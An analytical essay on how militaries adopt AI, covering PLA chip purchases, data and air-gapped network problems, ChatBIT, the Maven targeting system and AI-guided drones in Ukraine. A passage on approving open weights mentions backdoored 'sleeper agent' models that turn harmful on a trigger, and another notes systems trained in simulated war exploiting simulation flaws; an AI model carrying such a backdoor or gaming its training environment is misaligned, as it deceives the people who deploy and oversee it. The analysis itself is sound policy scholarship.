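The PLA can run models from China's own companies, so it is a good test of whether a well-funded military still feels short of computing power. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents that PLA units published over three years. Their analysis, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which the center's Emerging Technology Observatory published in April 2026, found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

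In July 2024, one unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, equal to about 1,100 processor cores running for a year. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 GPUs. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which American rules bar from sale to China, for research that used DeepSeek and Alibaba models to help simulate radar and infrared signatures. That July, another request was for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

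These are small orders. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, and their combined 1,280 GB of memory could not hold Kimi K3 at its normal precision. The two models the laboratory named have 70 billion and 32 billion weights, so three H100s would hold both at two bytes per weight. The laboratory probably wanted the rest to serve several researchers at once or to train the models further.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA cannot rely on American chips and does not need them. The procurement documents McFaul and Bresnick examined show that some units wanted them, though many of the documents require Chinese technology. The documents do not show whether suppliers delivered the chips, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate the scale of use. Secret purchases would not appear in public notices, so the absence of large orders there is weak evidence that none were made.

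PLA researchers were still looking for American GPUs after China had its own strong open models, so having the weights did not end their demand for computing power. McFaul and Bresnick go further and argue that tighter limits on China's companies would slow the PLA, because those companies train the models it uses.

### What a general model lacks

Language models learn mostly from public text, which may cover a tank's published specifications and the history of armoured warfare, but not which of an army's tanks broke down last week or how its intelligence officers grade a source. A force has two main ways to add this information.

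Retrieval gives a model military data without changing the model itself. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the force's files and adds them to the request. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once, so it can read several long manuals before answering. Retrieval works well for facts that change often, such as fuel stocks, but the files must be digital and searchable, and long requests use more computing power.

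Fine-tuning changes the model itself and is better suited to teaching skills, such as writing reports in a fixed format or recognizing vehicles in images from an unusual sensor. It requires collecting training examples, labeling them with correct answers, and getting permission to use them.

The US military is the world's best-funded and can buy any chip on the market, but it has trouble collecting and labelling its data. Steckler quotes the technology chief of a US Navy AI task force, who said the service captures only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. The manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's program for supplying its units with trusted AI, said in 2024 that the army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A vehicle's sensors may record everything, but a model cannot learn to predict engine failures from the recordings until a mechanic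 has marked which engines failed.

Clearing data for use is harder for a military than for a company. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that attackers can recover training data from a model by studying its answers. A force that fine-tunes a model on secret reports therefore has to treat the model as secret, and cannot share it with an ally not cleared to read the reports.

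More data can also cause new errors. Steckler gives the example of engineers who trained self-driving vehicles on crash records. The vehicles swerved so sharply to avoid accidents that they had more of them.

The computing needed for fine-tuning depends heavily on the method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which hold two copies of the weight, the latest correction, and two running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB, just within the capacity of sixteen H100s. This may explain the size of the PLA laboratory's order. Kimi K3 would need almost 45 TB, or about 160 B300s.

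A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a grid of weights with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + AB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and d columns, and r is a small number. Kimi K3's main layers have a width of 7,168. For a square grid of that size and an r of 16, W contains about 51 million numbers, and A and B together contain about 229,000, which is less than half of one percent. The extra memory for training applies only to those. LoRA lets a small team adapt a large model on roughly the hardware that it needs to run it, although the result may be worse if the new task is very different from what the model already knows.

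### Developers cut off from ordinary tools

Armed forces keep their most useful records on closed networks, which have no connection to the internet. This protects secrets but hinders AI developers, who normally download new software, data and models several times a week. *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes how this separation affects South Korean researchers who build military simulations. Four of the paper's five contributors have worked at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a defence research institute, so they know the problem first-hand.

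Without open-source tools, researchers have to write basic functions that others can download. They cannot use public datasets either, so they train models on smaller or artificial ones. To bring a model's published weights onto the network, a researcher needs approval from many officials and has to prove that the files pose no risk of viruses or hacking. If something goes wrong later, the researcher is held responsible. Lee and colleagues write that this makes people avoid new methods. The paper describes these effects but does not measure them, so it is hard to tell how much time researchers lose.

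Officials have good reasons to be careful about approving open models for secret networks. The vLLM command for starting Kimi K3 includes a setting that lets code from the model's download page run on the user's machine. When the model came out, the only usable versions of the software were large prebuilt packages that relied on several unfinished components. An officer who approves all this is trusting code from many outside developers. Weights can also hide problems that a virus scanner would miss. Khlaaf and colleagues warn of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular input triggers something harmful. Most armed forces would worry about this more when the model comes from a rival state, and the best open models currently come from China.

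Closed networks slow a military's adoption of AI but do not prevent it. South Korea's defence ministry had its own chatbot, GeDAI, by July 2024. Lee and colleagues recommend simpler approvals and more use of models from Korean companies such as Naver. Naver reviewed the paper and helped to run the laboratory that partly funded it, which is a reason to be cautious about the second recommendation. A state with capable AI companies can at least bring their engineers inside the network, while a state without such companies has to rely on outsiders or a few overworked officers.

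### ChatBIT

A Chinese paper described the ChatBIT project in June 2024, and Reuters reported on it that November. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built the chatbot on an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights. They wanted it to process intelligence and give reliable information to operational decision-makers, and hoped to use it later for planning and training.

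The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a typical model. The comparison is a little unfair because Llama had already learned general language from a dataset of that size, and fine-tuning sets are normally much smaller. In 2023, Stanford researchers turned Llama into a useful assistant with about 52,000 examples. Meta also had an obvious interest in making the project look unimportant.

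Nearly all the cost of a project this size is in the data, and the computing would have cost almost nothing. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the records averaged 500 tokens, one pass through all of them would take 6 × 13 billion × 50 million operations, about 4 × 10¹⁸. An H100 performs perhaps 3 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice, so one pass would take under four hours and three passes about eleven. Cloud companies rent out H100s for a few dollars an hour. Checking the records by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours, about two years of one person's work.

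According to Reuters, the researchers said that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured performance or say whether any unit had used the system, and outsiders could not test it. The models it outperformed are also unnamed, so the claim shows very little. It also omits the most important comparison, between a staff section that used ChatBIT and one that did not.

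ChatBIT shows that a PLA-linked team could adapt a foreign open model despite a licence that prohibited military use, but it is not evidence that the PLA integrated one into its operations. ChatBIT's base model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, was already outdated when Reuters reported the story, and an engineer can now download a much stronger model that runs on a single GPU.

### Personal data inside commercial models

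Khlaaf and colleagues dispute the idea that commercial models lack militarily useful data. Developers train these models on internet text that includes personal information about ordinary people, and sometimes on records from data brokers. Intelligence services want this information for surveillance and for choosing targets. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that a commercial model can therefore link personal data to a list of targets, and that no reliable method exists for removing the data from a model. They add that withholding weights would not solve this, because attackers can extract training data through ordinary access to a hosted model.

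Khlaaf and colleagues raise a reasonable concern about extracting information from models. Open weights make this easier, since anyone with a copy can question it as often as they like without being noticed. But they provide little evidence that models contain enough information to help with targeting. Their main precedents are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel used in Gaza, which they acknowledge are not general-purpose models. In another example, people identified strangers by connecting smart glasses to a language model, but a separate face-search service found the matching web pages, and the model only extracted names and jobs from them.

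A target list also needs current information. A model might provide an official's workplace from two years ago, but an attacker needs to know where that person is now. Intelligence services get this information from phones, cameras and informants, and a language model can help them sort through it. This suggests that open models give the biggest surveillance advantage to states that already collect a lot of data about people.

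### Who has combat data

Some of the most valuable military data can be collected only in war. Lee and colleagues note that South Korea has plenty of data on its own drones but little on its enemy's, and that recreating combat in experiments is too expensive to supply the rest. Navigation data for low-flying attack drones is also scarce, because satellite images cover the world from above and no comparable collection shows it from just over the treetops.

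Ukraine probably has the largest collection of recent combat footage that foreigners might be able to use. In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage since 2022. Much of it is useful for training AI models because it shows things like real vehicles under camouflage and the moments before and after a strike.

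Ukraine treats this data as something to trade. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said it would set up a system for allies to train AI models on the data. Foreign companies can also collect their own data by operating in Ukraine. Steckler describes American firms whose drones have flown thousands of missions there, including several firms that belong to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Russia has its own recordings of the same battles, and little is public about whether it shares them with China or Iran.

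The United States and Israel hold a different kind of combat data, mostly from air campaigns. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war with Iran, and each strike leaves a record of what analysts saw, what they decided and what the bomb hit. China has not fought a major war since 1979. The PLA can record exercises, but the opposing forces in them follow a script or at least do not fear for their lives.

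Combat data goes out of date quickly. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and smoke to mislead cameras. Some drone units now send blurrier pictures back to their pilots because weaker signals are harder for the enemy to detect, so a model trained on sharp footage may do badly on current video. Regular access to new recordings is therefore much more useful to an army than all of Ukraine's recordings from 2023.

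This data is also less useful for language models than its size suggests. Two million hours of drone video is excellent for teaching a small vision model to spot tanks. But a language model that helps a headquarters with orders and logistics needs text, such as message logs, supply requests and commanders' decisions, which Ukraine has more reason to keep secret.

### Which states each input holds back

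Computing power is the main constraint on states that have usable records and skilled engineers but cannot buy chips freely. It mostly affects those under sanctions or export controls that want to make a large model available across an entire force. It holds them back much less if they need only a translation or reporting tool for a few dozen people, because one GPU running a model like Gemma 4 is enough. Weight and power limits restrict computing on small drones, even for the richest militaries.

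Data is more likely to hold back wealthy states that can buy all the chips they want. The American and South Korean cases fit this pattern, because buying more GPUs would not get the US Army's records labeled or a researcher's software approved for a closed network. A long peace also limits the data available for tasks close to combat, and paper records, which are common in poorer armed forces, make data harder to use. A poor state with paper records may also lack chips, but buying them first would achieve little.

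Ukraine is in almost the opposite position to the rich, peaceful states. It has more recent combat footage than its allies but depends on foreign companies for its best chips and most of its strongest models, so both sides gain from the exchange Fedorov has offered.

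## Fitting a model into intelligence, targeting and weapons

A military with enough chips and usable records still has to connect a model to the systems its people work with, and how hard that is depends on the use. A translation model needs little more than a window to paste text into, but a model that helps direct air strikes needs live feeds from drones, satellites and radars, a current list of friendly aircraft, and permission to run on a secret network.

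The table ranks five military uses from the lightest integration burden to the heaviest, based on how many systems the model has to work with and how much harm a mistake can do before a person can correct it. Drone guidance connects to a single aircraft, but it ranks as a heavier burden than intelligence work because nobody can check it in the last seconds of a flight.

| Use | What the model must connect to | Role an open-weight model could play |
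|---|---|---|
| Translation and document summary | Files and a reader | The whole job |
| Cyber operations | Ordinary software tools and a network | Much of the work |
| Intelligence fusion and target nomination | Many sensors and databases, a shared map, weapons data | Answering questions and finding patterns once the sources are connected |
| Onboard drone autonomy | A camera and the flight controls | Small vision models only |
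| Battle management | Most of the force's sensors, units, weapons, airspace and radio frequencies | Drafting and comparing plans for commanders |

### Translation and summaries

Ukrainian forces collect intercepted Russian conversations, reports from civilians, and chat messages from their own soldiers, and some channels receive thousands of messages a day. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a Ukrainian system called Griselda processes them. Griselda transcribes the audio, picks out names, places and equipment, and links mentions of the same thing across messages. Transcribing and sorting intercepts by hand used to take large teams of analysts. Griselda's founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimates that the system cuts this labor by 99 percent, but he has reason to give a high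 number, and the estimate presumably leaves out the work of deciding whether a report is true.

Griselda then sends its results to Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, and crews send drones to check the location. Without this link, a staff could still get some of the benefit by reading the summaries on an ordinary screen.

The main problem is that models make things up. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a test in which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Models should do better at summarizing, because they can work from the document instead of relying on what they learned in training. They will still make errors, especially with slang, code words and poor radio audio. A reader who can compare the summary with the original will catch many of these errors, so the damage is usually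 small.

An open-weight model that runs on the staff's own machines suits this work very well, and the staff can replace it with a better one next year while changing almost nothing else.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations need little physical integration because the target is already a computer system. The model needs software tools, a network connection and a way to keep track of a long task, none of which has to be installed in a vehicle or aircraft. Open-weight models are strong at this kind of work, as AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks showed. A state that runs its own copy can also hide its attacks from the developer. Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

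Most of the remaining difficulty comes after the model has finished its task. Stolen files help only if analysts can find the important ones. Disabling a radar network helps an air force only if it happens as the aircraft arrive, so the people planning the cyber attack and the air operation have to work together. A model that makes mistakes can also alert the defenders or damage systems that civilians depend on. A military can therefore adopt open models for spying much more easily than for cyber attacks timed to support a battle.

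### Maven and the work of joining data

The US military uses the Maven Smart System for intelligence fusion, which combines information from many sources into one picture, and for target nomination, which proposes what to strike. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

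According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version of Maven that Central Command used for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and many of the sensors behind them had their own data formats. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that before Maven, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Another official said that staff had moved each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

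Maven puts these steps on one screen. A computer-vision model, which recognizes objects in images, draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite picture or drone video. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel, and the user can order the strike and watch the result.

Maven's vision models needed a great deal of human labelling. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be* quotes a former defence official who put the project's research and development budget at $257 million a year and said it employed 400 people to label images in eight-hour shifts. Much of the resulting data showed deserts and the vehicles common in Africa and the Middle East, so the models would need new data to work as well elsewhere.

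An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models, said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. These are an insider's round numbers, but they suggest how much a language model contributes. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency said language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. A military without those detections would have much less for its language model to work on, so it should not expect the same fivefold gain.

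The war with Iran in 2026 was Maven's largest test. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both are right, CSIS must be using a baseline other than 2003. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the pace of strikes need not be due to AI.

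The saving in staff is easier to believe. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. The exercises lacked a real enemy, but even a much smaller saving would matter to an army short of trained officers.

The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day over the 38 days, far below the 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process. By then something else probably limited the campaign, such as the number of aircraft, bombs or targets worth hitting, so a better model would have added little.

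It is also unclear how many of Maven's identifications were right. In the 18th Airborne Corps evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the figures date from 2024 and that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed. People are supposed to catch the errors, but reviewing 5,000 targets a day for five minutes each would take more than 400 hours of work, or about 50 people on eight-hour shifts.

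The most notorious failure of the war was an American strike on a school in Minab, which killed 156 people or more than 175, depending on the account. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases rather than a single AI error. These are failures of integration, a problem the US military had worked on for nine years.

Steckler judges that faster strikes brought the United States neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting, and compares them to the hundreds of thousands of sorties it flew over Vietnam. This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts targets as victories. Maven may still have been useful, because a war's political result depends on much besides targeting, and nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without it. But the clearest example of a military integrating a language model improved one step of a campaign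 without deciding its outcome.

### Replacing the model inside Maven

In 2026 the Pentagon had to plan for running Maven without Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply switch on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

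An open-weight model would have prevented the contract dispute, since no developer can withdraw it or enforce terms on a secret network, but the work that Michael described would have remained. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months, while developers release new models every few months. Open models trail hosted ones by only a few months, so a military on that schedule would lose more time to its own approvals than to using open models.

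Palantir says its software works with many different models. If so, an open-weight model could realistically serve as the language component of a system like Maven, and that component is the easiest for a state to get. The data connections, labelled images and weapons databases took the Pentagon years and well over a billion dollars.

Ukraine has built a similar system, Delta, with less money. Delta takes in tens of terabytes of video, images, sound and text a day and puts enemy positions on a map that almost every unit commander can open on a phone or tablet. In 2022 a volunteer team that later joined the defence ministry began training models on footage from roadside cameras. Those models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and the fighting moved away from the roads. The team switched to drone footage, wrote common rules for labelling it, and trained many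 small models for particular cameras and altitudes. The military also increasingly requires companies that sell it reconnaissance drones to connect them to Delta, so it avoids much of the later work of joining separate systems.

### Drones in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. They often fail near the target because Russian jammers protecting valuable equipment cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, hills and buildings block the signal, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late.

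AI guidance takes over for the last stretch of the drone's flight. In The Fourth Law's system, the pilot finds a vehicle and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the vehicle. One algorithm then follows the vehicle while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the outline of the target. The drone no longer needs the radio link, so jamming has little effect.

The 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine found that such guidance raised the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs one or two. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance module $300, the price Steckler reports, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $1,100. Earlier reports put The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, which would make the saving larger.

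These success rates are rough estimates. The CSIS study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar increase, from 20 to 80 percent, but it relies on one brigade's preliminary data. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI, so a unit of experts would gain less than a unit of beginners.

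Counting every drone that reaches its target as a success also overstates the results. Ukrainian units expect the drone to land within a reasonable distance of the chosen point. It will probably hit a tank, but it may miss the weakly armoured part, and the tank may survive with damage.

Despite these limits, the modules spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly two million, or about 0.5 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance. Axe (2026) wrote in July that the technology had become widespread on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The fixed-wing drones began hitting supply convoys within about 150 miles of the front. Ding and Dafoe's decades-long timetable for general-purpose technologies does not fit this case, probably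 because the module improves an existing weapon and crews need little training to use it. Operators can learn to use one in 30 minutes to a day, whereas an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

A human pilot still finds and chooses the target in almost all cases. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every uncrewed system in the war needed at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In September, *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. The title of Radio Svoboda's *Found, Struck, Already Without an Operator* suggests that some units may have gone further. On December 2, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission.

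Choosing a target is much harder for a drone than following one that a pilot has picked. The drone has to tell a working tank from a wreck or a decoy, a soldier from a civilian, and a friendly vehicle from an enemy one. Small onboard computers can run only weaker versions of vision models, which makes this harder still.

Fitting the modules also takes work. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, sells a kit that needs several weeks to a month of manual adjustment for each new type of drone. AI agents that write software may shorten this, but somebody still has to mount the camera and test-fly the drone.

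The openly published models that help here are small vision models, not large language models. Ukrainian engineers save time and money by starting from open-source vision software, which they retrain on combat footage. They keep the retrained versions secret. The enemy gets the model on every drone that crashes behind its lines, so companies encrypt the onboard software. According to CSIS, an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

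### Battle management

Battle management means deciding which units do what, when, and with which weapons, while keeping them out of each other's way. A model that did this would need most of what Maven has, plus the orders, position and condition of every unit. It would also have to manage airspace that artillery shells, helicopters and hundreds of drones use at the same time. Human controllers now assign routes and heights, and Steckler doubts that this method can cope with so many drones. Radio frequencies also need coordinating. In Ukraine, the army's jammers frequently interfere with its own drones.

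The United States has pursued a connected command system for all its services since 2019, and Maven is now central to that effort. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent program. It requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, in the 2027 budget. Yet in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider effort. It also found that the services were duplicating work and that restrictive rules kept them from sharing data.

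A mistake in battle management can spread through a whole force before anyone notices. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries working in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries had a narrow task and had been tested for decades, but their operators had learned to trust the system and had no good way to question it.

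Testing in advance is also difficult because no simulation of war exactly matches real war. An AI system can master a board game by playing against itself because a simulated board is identical to a real one. CSIS warns that a system trained in a simulated war may learn to exploit the simulation's flaws instead of learning useful tactics.

Commanders may also refuse to use the AI tools they have. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain who was unsure about relying on an AI software update in combat put off installing it. An open-weight model could draft plans, compare options or answer a commander's questions in such a system. It would be one of the cheapest parts, and the same doubts would apply to it.

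### Eight barriers, and which of them war removes

In his study of the US military, Steckler explains why integration is slow even with money and good technology. He chose autonomous drones as his case because they are among the hardest uses of AI. Drawing on his own service and interviews, some with people at defence companies, he sorted the obstacles into eight overlapping groups and judged how each would change in a total war against an equally strong enemy.

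| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Weak vision models on small devices | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviation's slow pairing of crewed and uncrewed aircraft | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a plan for thousands of drones, delivered only hundreds by its 2025 deadline | Shrinks quickly |
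| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an aging surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Dependence on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output grows, but the worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | A Navy helicopter drone took seven years from contract to clearance | Speeds up, but minimum safety standards remain |
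| Integration complexities | Replicator's drones arrived without guidance on how units should use them | Remains hard |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Loosens somewhat, but commanders keep control |

The judgments about war are based mainly on evidence from Ukraine, which supports them fairly well. Ukraine's leaders first dismissed FPV drones as too crude, then changed their minds under pressure from the front. Testing and approving uncrewed systems took one to two years before the 2022 invasion and now takes as little as two weeks. But after years of trying to stop, Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts.

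Steckler's study relies on interviews, and people at defence companies have reasons to blame the Pentagon's procedures. It does not measure how much delay each barrier causes. It also covers only one military, which is unusually large and secure. A small army might have far less bureaucracy and far fewer engineers.

Software avoids some of these barriers. A headquarters can install an open-weight model without a drone factory, and Steckler notes that digital tools are cheaper to test than physical ones. The model still needs servers, network approval and users who trust it. War can speed up approval, but it does not by itself produce data connections or trained staff.

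How much war helps a military adapt also depends on how threatened the country feels and how long the fighting lasts. The United States took years to write new counterinsurgency doctrine during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which never endangered its existence. Ukraine improvised many of its AI tools after the 2022 invasion, but it has had more than four years of war to do so. A state in a five-week air war would have to fight with the tools its staffs had already connected and learned to use.

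## Doctrine, personnel and command

A model can work well and reach the people who need it without making a force better at fighting. Suppose a brigade's staff needs an hour to find a target and another hour to get permission to strike it. A model that cuts the search to two minutes still leaves a total of 62 minutes. To go much faster, the brigade has to change who may give permission. According to Steckler, some American pilots in Afghanistan waited an hour for permission that had taken about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s. Stricter rules protect civilians, and the need for that protection remains when a model finds targets faster.

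### What has to change around a working model

Units need people who understand both the model and the unit's work. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, recommends placing AI engineers in ordinary squadrons. He imagines one who starts by automating schedules and paperwork, then notices harder problems, such as fuel planning, after watching crews at work. Engineers and crews would first try each tool where a mistake would do little harm, so the first flight with a new fuel planner would not cross an ocean. Sweeney also wants one senior officer to run the effort for six to ten years, far longer than officers usually stay in a job.

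Specialists also need good career prospects. Horowitz cites the political scientist Stephen Rosen's finding that militaries adopt major innovations when they change their promotion rules to favor officers with the new skills. The US Army has done closer to the opposite. According to Steckler, soldiers in its Artificial Intelligence Scholar program have had worse promotion results than the army as a whole. Its drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter pilots and still have to do the menial chores of their rank.

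Other personnel have to learn when to trust the model. Operators can trust it too much, a problem known as automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines this as over-relying on an automated system even when the evidence contradicts it. Operators can also trust the model too little and work around it. Good training lets officers see the model fail on their own kind of work, so that they know which answers to check. This requires testers as well as instructors. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by half, according to Kane and Chaudhry, or by nearly three-quarters, according to Steckler.

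Battle plans have to let forces act on faster information. An army gains little from learning at noon where the enemy will cross a river if its artillery may fire only at targets that headquarters approved the night before. Commanders have to keep some forces uncommitted and let junior officers redirect them, which in many armies would be a bigger change than installing the software.

### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgment

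The best-known argument about these human requirements is in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. They treat machine learning as a cheap way to predict, meaning to fill in missing information from available data. Recognizing a tank in a photograph and translating a sentence are both predictions in this sense.

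A decision requires data, judgment and action as well as prediction. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, defines judgment as deciding what outcomes are worth. For example, a model can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the bother of carrying an umbrella.

A simplified strike decision works the same way. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is an enemy missile launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher, and C the harm of hitting a civilian truck by mistake. Striking does more good than harm on average if

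p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

A commander who considers a mistaken shot nine times as bad as a successful one is good needs to be more than 90 percent sure before firing. One who considers it four times as bad needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If the model gives a probability of 85 percent, the first commander holds fire and the second shoots. A more accurate model would not settle how heavily they should weigh a mistake against a success.

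When something becomes easier to get, demand usually rises for the things used with it. Easier prediction therefore raises the value of good data and sound judgment. A staff that used to consider ten possible targets a day may now have to weigh a thousand. Open-weight models make prediction easier for every state, so by this argument the states that gain most are those that already have reliable records and officers who decide well.

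In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), they sort military tasks by these two conditions.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

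When a commander can state in advance what to do in every case, one decision can govern thousands of machines and senior commanders gain power, but when circumstances vary too much for that, junior people have to make more of the decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to be mostly too varied for decisions to be made in advance. They say a corporal would need to understand local politics, question the data behind a prediction and reprogram the system when something unexpected happens, but few armies have many corporals who can do all three.

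They also expect enemies to attack data and judgment, or to change the problem the model has learned to solve. Steckler cites a test in which US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

Horowitz argued that organization determines how widely a military technology spreads. Goldfarb and Lindsay, in a note reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop, agree and add that organization also determines how armies use AI once they have it. Their argument is strongest when "judgment" means choosing goals. But judgment also includes an experienced officer's sense of what an ambiguous report means, and much of that is prediction. Better models could take over some of this prediction, which would reduce the advantage of armies with experienced officers.

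### The argument in recent wars

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 supports part of this. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. American targeting doctrine requires staff to identify the target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review, so reaching that rate would require many more reviewers or much shallower reviews. The apparent data failures behind the strike on the school in Minab fit the claim that data become more important as prediction gets easier.

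Israel's Lavender system shows the risk when human review does not keep up with an AI system's output. An investigation by +972 Magazine reported that Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at 10 percent, and that reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each person. If the error rate was right and reviewers caught few of the mistakes, roughly 3,700 people were wrongly listed. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

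Other evidence fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument less well. They expected the added complexity to cause delay and confusion, but American strikes came much faster than in 2003. The 18th Airborne Corps exercises also suggest that AI can cut the number of people an army needs, although those who remain presumably have to make harder decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI would make wars less decisive has held up better, since the faster strikes did not bring the United States strategic success.

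"Prediction and Judgment" (2022) predicted that the most promising military uses of AI would resemble commercial ones, such as personnel management and logistics. That forecast missed AI guidance for attack drones, which has since spread quickly in Ukraine. The paper's framework does fit this use, because Ukrainian developers have plenty of footage and a pilot has already chosen the target when the software takes over.

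### Personnel systems and copying foreign armies

Armies can send officers abroad and buy foreign equipment yet change very little. Laksmana (2019), in *Imitation Game*, compares Japan, which rebuilt its forces on Western lines between 1868 and 1912, with Indonesia during the Cold War, whose army had thousands of American-trained officers but did not come to resemble the American army much.

He attributes the difference to how the foreign ideas arrived and how the army managed careers and education. Japan hired French, German and British trainers on commercial contracts, so it could choose what to learn and adapt it. The United States offered Indonesia training mainly to combat communism and had less interest in remodeling its army.

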